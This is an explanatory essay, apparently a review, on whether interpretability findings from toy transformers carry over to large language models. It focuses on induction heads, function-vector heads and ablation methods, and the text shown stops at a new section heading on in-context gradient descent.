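# Why interpretability findings in toy transformers may not hold in large language models

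## Toy transformers, production language models and the meaning of transfer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what the finished network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out from the weights and the network's internal activity.

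Much of the field's most detailed knowledge comes from very small transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzed networks of at most two layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96. Its rationale was that modern models are so large and complex that it made sense to begin with the simplest ones and work up. A finding about one model transfers when it also holds in another. A computation traced completely in a two-layer network may also run in a large language model, run there in altered form, be missing, or be present but hardly matter. For most toy findings, whether they transfer is unknown until somebody checks.

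### Inside a transformer block

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The body of the network is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of these layers reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If $h$ is the residual stream entering a block, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

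$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers added, and a researcher can split a prediction into contributions from individual parts of the model. This additive structure is a large part of why transformers can be analyzed this way.

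An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position it computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $s$ sets the attention weight $A_{t,s}$, and the head writes a weighted sum of the values:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_s A_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

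Elhage and colleagues stressed that an attention head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head moves information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and how that information affects the destination token.

The MLP works on one position at a time, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each resulting number separately, and the second matrix maps the result back to the original length. The intermediate numbers are the MLP neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so a full account of a model can hardly leave them out.

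### Finding and testing a circuit

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that together carry out an identified computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a circuit as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLP layers or represented features, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University give the usual steps for finding and testing a circuit. Researchers pick a behaviour, guess which components produce it, intervene on them, and work out how they communicate. They then check whether the circuit could be smaller and whether it still accounts for the behaviour on other inputs.

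If each word is one token, a model with two attention layers can predict that "Potter" follows "Mrs Potter smiled. Then Mrs" by using two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at the position of "Potter" that the preceding token was "Mrs". In the second layer, an induction head's query at the final "Mrs" matches any position where "Mrs" was recorded as the preceding token, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises that token's logit.

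Ablation tests this explanation by switching off a component. The researcher sets the previous-token head's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. If the explanation is right, the induction head will have nothing to match, and the probability of "Potter" will fall.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher also runs the model on "Mrs Dursley smiled. Then Mrs", records the induction head's output at the last position, and inserts it into the "Potter" run. If the prediction switches to "Dursley", that output carries the name. Patching the previous-token head in the same way should change little, because the information it passes on ("preceded by Mrs") is the same in both texts. Ablation would still show that the head is needed. Detecting its role by patching requires a second text with a different title, such as "Mr Potter smiled. Then Mrs".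 The components that patching can detect therefore depend on the pair of inputs.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and his colleagues ran a stricter test on real two-layer models, described in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They replaced each head's attention scores with the ones the theory prescribes and measured how much of the loss from ablating the head this recovered. The replacement recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The theory therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even though these models had no MLPs.

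Ablation tests are harder to interpret in larger models and require more computation. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that, once MLPs are present, removing a head can shift the inputs to a later MLP and disrupt its neurons even if the head had no real role. An MLP may also use two heads but work well enough with one, so that removing either has little effect. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the parameter count $N$, and each ablation takes computation on the order of $N$, so testing every head takes about $N^{1.33}$. A model a thousand times larger therefore needs about ten thousand times the computation. Weaker results in large models sometimes reflect weaker tests, and Olsson and colleagues did not run complete ablations on their largest models.

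### Three kinds of model

A toy transformer is one that researchers simplify so that they can analyse it fully, by keeping it very small, training it on a narrow synthetic task, or removing standard parts. A small pretrained model, such as GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, has the same standard parts as a large model and also learns from broad text, but has far fewer parameters. It is not a toy in this sense, although papers sometimes call it one. A production language model is a large model that its developer pretrains on broad text, trains further, and deploys to users.

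The table lists two toy models, one small pretrained model and two production models. The addition model comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The parameter totals for the two toy models are calculated from their published dimensions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights at the end of 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

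| Model | Kind | Layers and width | Parameters | Training data | Objective | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer attention-only model of Olsson and colleagues | Toy | 2 layers, width 768, 12 heads per layer, no MLPs | About 4.7 million, excluding embeddings | About 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code | Next token | None |
| Modular-addition model of Nanda and colleagues | Toy | 1 layer, width 128, 4 heads, 512 MLP neurons | About 0.23 million | About 3,830 sums, 30% of all 12,769 | The answer to $a+b$ modulo 113 | None |
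| GPT-2 small | Small pretrained | 12 layers, width 768, 12 heads per layer | 124 million | About 40 gigabytes of web text | Next token | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Production | 32 layers, width 4,096, 32 heads per layer | 8 billion | About 15 trillion tokens | Next token | Instruction and preference tuning |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Production | 61 layers, width 7,168, mixture of experts | 671 billion, of which 37 billion act on each token | 14.8 trillion tokens | Next token, plus one token further ahead | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

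The two toy models are simplified in different ways. The attention-only model learned next-token prediction from ordinary text, much as GPT-2 did, but it lacks depth and MLPs. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced this kind of model, called the missing MLPs a major weakness of their work. The addition model has an MLP, but its input is always two numbers and an equals sign, and it learns to produce only the answer. Findings from the attention-only model therefore come from a setting closer to that of a large language model, at least in data and objective.

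### Four differences that vary together

Toy and production models differ in at least four ways: architecture, training objective, training data and parameter count. Architectural differences include the number of layers, the presence of MLPs and normalisation, and the variant of attention. Llama 3, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The training objective differs most plainly when developers tune a model on human preferences or by reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text.

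These differences usually occur together for practical reasons. A researcher who wants to read an algorithm off the weights needs a small network, which can learn only a fraction of what broad text contains, so a narrow task suits it better. The narrow task comes with its own objective, and researchers also remove parts of the architecture that complicate the analysis, as Nanda and colleagues did with layer normalisation. Cost links the features of production models in a similar way. A developer who pays for billions of parameters also pays for trillions of tokens, adopts attention variants that make a large model cheaper to run, and trains the model further so that people will want to use it.

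Suppose a researcher searches Llama-3.1-8B for the algorithm that the one-layer toy uses to add modulo 113 and does not find it. The model's eight billion parameters may leave enough room to store all 12,769 answers. Web text may contain so few sums modulo 113 that training does not push the model to learn them, or getting them right may barely change a loss averaged over trillions of other tokens. Thirty-two layers may also permit a method that one layer does not. The failed search is equally consistent with all of these explanations. To attribute the failure to one difference, a researcher has to change it and hold the others fixed.

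*When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (Liu, 2026) recommends moving from a toy model to a real one by changing one feature at a time. The network and the data can each range from simple to complex, and they can be varied separately. If the toy and real models behave differently, the step at which the behaviour changes points to the cause. Liu describes a student who had reproduced a puzzling effect of an image-generating model in a toy with a simple network and simple data, but could not tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu suggested keeping the complex network and reducing the data to ten images, one per category.

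Some language-model experiments come close to this standard. Olsson and colleagues trained models of one to six layers with and without MLPs, on the same text in the same order, to isolate the effect of the MLPs. They then repeated the training on internet books alone to isolate the effect of the data. Their larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, differ from the small ones in more than size. Some of their heads can attend only within a fixed window, the models get wider as they get deeper, and the training data is an improved version. The Pythia models from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI allow a better comparison across sizes because they were all trained on the same data. The natural way to study later training is to compare a model before and after it, and Meta publishes both versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

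Toy and large models can also differ by chance. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Most circuit papers study one instance. But the same kind of head can appear in different layers of two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, so a mismatch between a toy and a large model may have nothing to do with the toy model's size or simplicity.

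### What can transfer

"The finding transfers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

In the weakest sense, a representation transfers if the second model has the same feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. In the "Mrs Potter" example, this would be a direction encoding which token came before the current one. A component transfers if the second model has a part that does the same job, such as a head that attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. An algorithm transfers only if its steps match too.

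Induction heads show how a component can transfer from a toy transformer to a larger model without its algorithm. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head purely by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, and GPT-2 has heads that meet this definition. But they saw evidence that some of these heads use a different algorithm from the one found in toy transformers. In this algorithm, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes along its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. An intervention designed around the toy transformer's algorithm could easily fail on these heads.

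The fourth level is importance to behaviour. A circuit may be present in a large model and run the same steps, yet account for little of what the model does because other circuits contribute more. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility as an objection to their own thesis. They noted that larger models have more heads and can combine them in ways small models cannot, and that together those combinations might matter more than induction heads. This level matters most to anyone who wants to predict or control a deployed model, and it is also where the compute needed for ablation is the greatest obstacle. A few runs of the model are enough to find a head that behaves like one in a toy model, but showing that the larger model depends on it requires interventions over a range of inputs wide enough to represent the behaviour.

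### Universality and the matching of circuits

The universality hypothesis is the reason to expect any transfer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it in *Zoom In* as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found neurons that detect curves, and neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in image classifiers with four different architectures. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

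"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its evidence for universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits, as anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur and dogs. The paper argues that proper evidence would require characterising several features carefully, finding them in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look each one up in any new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and "hope they stop changing every year".

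Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Weak universality holds that models converge on similar algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality holds that the internal representations themselves converge. They find support for the weak form in features, attention patterns and circuits that recur across models and scales. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from overall measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. More systematic evidence has since come from vision models. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) extracted features jointly from pairs of large image classifiers and found that a few hundred shared features per pair were enough to reach 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. This is encouraging, but two large classifiers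 that perform the same task are a much easier case than a toy transformer and a production language model.

Any such comparison needs a rule for deciding when two circuits are the same. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", which link adjectives to their nouns, as heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. Taken literally, this says nothing about any other model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Retrain the network from a different random start and the job may fall to head 3. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains match cell for cell, and they get round it by comparing cells by function, anatomy, firing patterns and gene expression. Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

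- **Functional:** the circuits do the same job. Ablating the noun phrase heads makes both models lose track of which adjective belongs to which noun.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training, say after the first two billion tokens.
- **Positional:** they sit at a similar depth, say halfway up the stack, whether that is layer 3 of 6 or layer 12 of 24.
- **Relational:** they connect to other parts in the same way. In both models, the noun phrase heads take input from a previous-token head.
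- **Configurational:** their weights have a similar geometry, so that heads with this job occupy the same region of weight space.

Trott treats the functional match as the minimum and the other four as further evidence, which need not all agree. In his own measurements, previous-token heads formed at nearly the same time across Pythia models but not consistently in the same layer. He also argues that automatic circuit-finding tools will not make the question moot. Running them on every new model would produce many separate circuit diagrams, he says, and researchers would still need terms to describe how those diagrams agree and differ.

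What we can learn from a functional match between two attention heads depends on how we define their function. If "same job" means the same attention pattern on a test sequence, two heads can match even though one drives its model's output and the other barely affects it. If it means that ablating each head does similar damage to its model, the match also provides some evidence about the heads' importance. Trott's study of previous-token heads used only attention patterns, which he lists as its main limitation.

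Trott considers the induction circuit from the "Mrs Potter" example the best candidate for a circuit that transfers. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths and depend on an earlier head in the same way. These similarities cover four of the five axes, and Trott knew of no study that had examined the fifth.

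## Induction heads in two-layer models and in larger language models

Researchers first found the induction circuit in two-layer attention-only models and have since looked for it in models with thousands of times as many parameters. Heads that pass the behavioural test for induction appear in all the multi-layer language models discussed below, and they form at a fairly predictable point in training. The claim that these heads account for most of what a model learns from its context holds for small attention-only models, but whether it holds for larger models depends on how one measures learning from context.

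### How the circuit completes a repeated pattern

The "Mrs Potter" circuit works for any repeated pattern A B … A. Let the first A be at position $s$, B at $s+1$, and the second A at $t$. The previous-token head copies information about A into position $s+1$, which then holds information about both tokens in different directions of the residual stream. The induction head's key matrix reads the direction that represents the preceding token, so the key at $s+1$ represents A and matches the query at $t$. Its value and output matrices read the other direction and copy B.

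The match between key and query is the step that needs two layers. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the embeddings of the two tokens, and let $W_{\text{prev}}$ be the matrix by which the previous-token head transforms what it reads. Leaving out scaling, normalisation and positional information, the induction head's attention score from $t$ to $s+1$ is

$$(W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K e_B) \;+\; (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K W_{\text{prev}}\, e_A).$$

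The second term is large whenever the token before $s+1$ is the same as the current token, whatever that token is, so the circuit works on random sequences that the model never saw in training. A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the second term, so its score has only the first, which depends only on the identities of A and B. Training could make the first term large for "Mrs" and "Potter", but the score would be just as large in a text where "Potter" had never followed "Mrs". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a theoretical exception for one-layer models, but it requires an exponentially larger hidden dimension.

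In a sufficiently simple setting, three numbers can describe an entire induction circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to read a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and to output that item's label. They proved that if a simplified version of the model starts with all its weights at zero, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. In practice, only three of these mattered. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the matching label, and one outputs that label. When the researchers let training change only these three, the induction head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner.

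Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads at this level of detail in models with MLPs. For larger models, they relied on indirect evidence from how the heads behave and what happens during training.

### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads perform most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size, partly by following a looser rule than exact copying. Under this rule, a head completes A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. The paper measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts.

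"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It then stayed at about that level, even across models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their token-loss difference never grew much.

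The predictions that changed during the jump were the ones an induction head would affect. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. The model got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". The mistake is at least as strong evidence for induction heads as the improvement, since a general gain in ability would not make the model worse at predicting a name.

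Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so they also intervened on the architecture. If induction heads are what improves in-context learning, then a one-layer model that can form them should improve too. They mixed each key with the key from the position before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns for itself. The key at B now contains information about A without any help from an earlier layer. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models made the jump they had previously missed, and models with two or more layers made it earlier than before. Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads.

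"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of what individual heads do in large models. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one head attended to the earlier translation of the next word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped with an invented classification task, in which a month and an animal made category 0, a month and a fruit category 1, and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Both heads also passed the ordinary test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens. These examples make it plausible that induction heads in large models follow a looser rule, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, but they are too few to show how much of in-context learning the rule explains.

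Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

There were no ablations for the full-scale models, and there were only about 15 checkpoints of each over the whole of training, too few to time the changes closely. The jump could also be the point at which a model learns to use the output of one layer in another, in which case other combinations of heads might appear along with induction heads. After the jump, the token-loss difference stays flat but the loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so new mechanisms could be forming without changing the difference.

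### Function-vector heads

A head that copies literally cannot complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", because the right answer, "small", appears nowhere in the prompt and "big" has not appeared before. Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms for such cases, including a form of gradient descent inside the forward pass. Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that certain attention heads write a compact representation of the task, a function vector, into the residual stream. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without useful examples is often enough to make the model perform the task.

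Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured the head's attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

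The function-vector score comes from a form of activation patching. The researchers first record a head's average output $\bar a_{\text{task}}$ over many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer demonstrates the task, and substitute the recorded average for the head's output. The score is the resulting gain in the model's output for the correct answer $y$:

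$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a_{\text{task}})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Induction scores and function-vector scores are highest for mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15%. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical head of either type ranks at roughly the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Ablating the top induction heads will therefore remove some heads that also carry function vectors, and the experimenter may attribute the damage to the wrong mechanism.

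To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores when they ablated induction heads, and kept the 2% with the highest induction scores when they ablated function-vector heads. They ablated between 1 and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

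Without the exclusion rule, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. With the rule, this difference almost vanished in models above one billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance, and the gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Function-vector scores in that model were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest it may be too small for function-vector heads to form.

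The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score measures causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt avoided the simplest kind of circularity by testing the heads on tasks other than the 26 they used for scoring, but they still chose heads that had proved useful in few-shot prompts. The exclusion rule also attributes the effect of any head that does both jobs to function vectors. Even so, if induction itself drove few-shot learning in the larger models, removing the remaining induction heads should have hurt performance more than removing random heads.

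The finding shows that a toy result can transfer at one level but not another. Induction heads appear in all 12 models, with similar scores at every size, so the component has transferred. But they matter less to few-shot learning as models grow, and ablating them in the larger models has almost no measurable effect on it.

### Why the choice of measure reverses the verdict

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations, with the same exclusion rule, and measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the few-shot result, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing induction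 heads from attention-only models eliminated nearly all of the token-loss difference, but those models had no MLPs, and no heads were excluded from ablation.

The split has held up in a newer model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of ablation on language models with up to three billion parameters. In their main comparison, at 3B parameters, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

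They also measured the damage separately at each position in the text, which helps explain the disagreement. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the first few tokens. The damage from removing induction heads started small and grew with position, as expected of heads that need earlier text to copy from. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so an ablation that adds 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves it unchanged, even though the model has become worse at both positions.

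In the standard 3B model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens. Induction heads still had a larger effect on the token-loss difference, because it measures only how the damage changes along the text. A large effect on this measure is therefore good evidence that a head uses distant context, but weaker evidence that the model depends on the head.

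Kapl and colleagues also found that a model's training history changes how much it relies on induction heads. They compared a standard model, which had 36 layers from the start, with one that began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of its own layers. Both saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. At the larger ablation fractions, removing induction heads hurt the grown model more on both measures. Parameter count cannot explain this difference, because the two models end up with the same size and depth. The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already doing induction before the first duplication. A third model, which ran one block of eight layers twice in each forward pass, also relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

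### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Induction heads may still matter to few-shot learning because some may develop into function-vector heads during training, which ablating a finished model cannot reveal. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of these function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

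Yin and Steinhardt offer two interpretations of how induction heads relate to function-vector heads. In the first, induction gives the model an easy way to use context, and some induction heads later develop into function-vector heads, which are more effective. In the second, a function-vector head combines induction with another mechanism, and its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. The second interpretation is hard to reconcile with the ablations, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never show any induction. A more direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

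Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, which fits Olsson and colleagues' account. But it kept rising for the rest of training, while induction scores levelled off or fell slightly. The token-loss difference was flat over the corresponding period in Olsson and colleagues' own models, so a study that relied on that measure alone could easily have missed the continued rise in few-shot accuracy.

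### Tasks that depend on induction heads

Induction heads remain causally necessary for repeating or continuing a pattern in the prompt, even in models much larger than those in which researchers first found them. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested models of seven to nine billion parameters on ordered recall. Each prompt contained 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list in order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally moved to the correct next letter with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads, about 5% of the model's heads, lowered this probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90.

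The effect varied across models. Removing 25 induction heads from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B barely lowered its score, to 0.91, but removing 50 lowered it to zero. Removing 50 random heads made no difference. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads lowered the score slightly more than removing 25 induction heads did (to 0.46, compared with 0.54). Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test.

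A second experiment by Bajaj and colleagues shows that a model can have induction heads and still make little use of them on a given prompt. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. This is the simplest form of the A B … A pattern. The base Gemma model assigned a probability of about 7% to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. Base Llama assigned it about 0.1%, hardly more than it gave the other words. Yet the same Llama model copied the lists of letters almost perfectly. The prompt with the letters includes ten demonstrations of copying, which the word list lacks. In the models that clearly preferred the following word, removing 100 induction heads sharply reduced that preference.

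Induction heads can also support more than literal copying. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which a token's successor depends on the chunk it is in. If the chunks are *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, then *c* leads to *a* in the second chunk and to *b* in the third. In the harder version, the chunks form larger repeating units. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3B model stayed above chance, but its accuracy dropped severely. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

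The circuit behind this ability in Qwen has the same two kinds of head as the toy model, with the same connection between them, but the information passing between them is richer. The induction heads in later layers learned, over the course of the prompt, to attend to the successor from the right chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to any successor. When Saanum and colleagues removed a single previous-token head from the 1.5B model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, although the toy account predicts that it should lose track of them altogether. It did almost completely lose the ability to choose the successor from the right context. The previous-token head was evidently passing on information about a longer stretch of text, and some other component could supply the identity of the preceding token.

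Even plain copying can depend on MLPs, which attention-only toy models leave out. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models, all of which contain heads with induction scores of at least 0.87, where a random head would score about 0.01. Removing the best induction head made the models worse at completing a copied sequence, and removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. In Pythia-70M, the score for copying fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. The comparison shows that the copying circuit depends on the MLP, but not that the MLP performs the copying, because an MLP is a much bigger part of the network than one head.

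### When induction heads form

Timing has carried over better than importance. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict when induction heads appear from facts known before training starts. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, varying the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). They then added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Across 35 models, the number of updates $U$ before induction heads began to form closely followed

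$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update covers $B \times C$ tokens, where $B$ is batch size and $C$ is context length, so the number of training tokens needed for induction heads to appear is proportional to $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size makes them appear after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. Model size, when added as a third predictor, had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero.

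Whether induction heads form also depends on the statistics of the training text. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which leave little room for repetition. To find out how much repetition a model needs, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from natural word-pair statistics while controlling two quantities. *Frequency* is how often a token from earlier in the text appears again (A B … A), and *reliability* is how often the same token then follows it (A B … A B). They trained 60 models on different combinations and found a fairly sharp boundary below which induction heads failed to form. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed once reliability reached 0.3, but at a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, whatever the frequency.

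In another experiment with wholly artificial languages, no clear induction attention developed unless each token depended on the one before it. Other properties of natural language mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the artificial language where a few words were very common and words fell into categories whose members behaved alike. A toy task with a lot of reliable repetition can therefore produce induction heads without resembling natural language in any other way, so finding them there is little evidence that the toy shares anything else with a language model.

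Muşat and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite trend in models they trained on ordinary text, where induction heads emerged in fewer updates when contexts were longer. The training data probably explains the difference. In the toy task, exactly one item-label pair answers the question, so a longer context only adds wrong pairs to search through. The proof also assumes that each update averages over all possible data, so a longer context cannot make an update more informative. In ordinary text, a longer context puts more tokens into each update and contains more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues accept that longer contexts also make retrieval harder, but in their setting the other two effects appear to outweigh this.

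The previous-token head, the first half of the circuit, shows similar regularity. Trott measured attention to the preceding token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds of each. In all four sizes, this attention rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all 36 training runs explained 95% of the variation. The heads' positions were much less regular. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only a weak tendency towards the middle layers. A researcher studying a new Pythia model therefore knows roughly when in training to look for these heads, but still has to search for their location.

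Trott did find an effect of size. In larger models, attention to the preceding token began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. This is compatible with the size-independent rule for induction heads because it concerns different heads. An early previous-token head does not guarantee an early induction head, since the second layer still has to learn to use it. The 95% confidence interval reported by Aoyama and colleagues also allows for a modest effect, in which a thirtyfold increase in parameters would bring induction heads forward by about a third. Trott held the data, batch size and context size fixed and had nine seeds per model, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Part of the effect he found may also come from tracking the strongest head in each model. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-70M has 48, so the larger model has more chances for one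 of them to specialise early.

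## Gradient descent in context: a toy trained on regression and models trained on text

Some researchers have proposed that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by running gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so this kind of learning would have to happen in its activations. The clearest evidence for it comes from toy transformers trained only to solve regression problems, whereas language models are trained to predict text.

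### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

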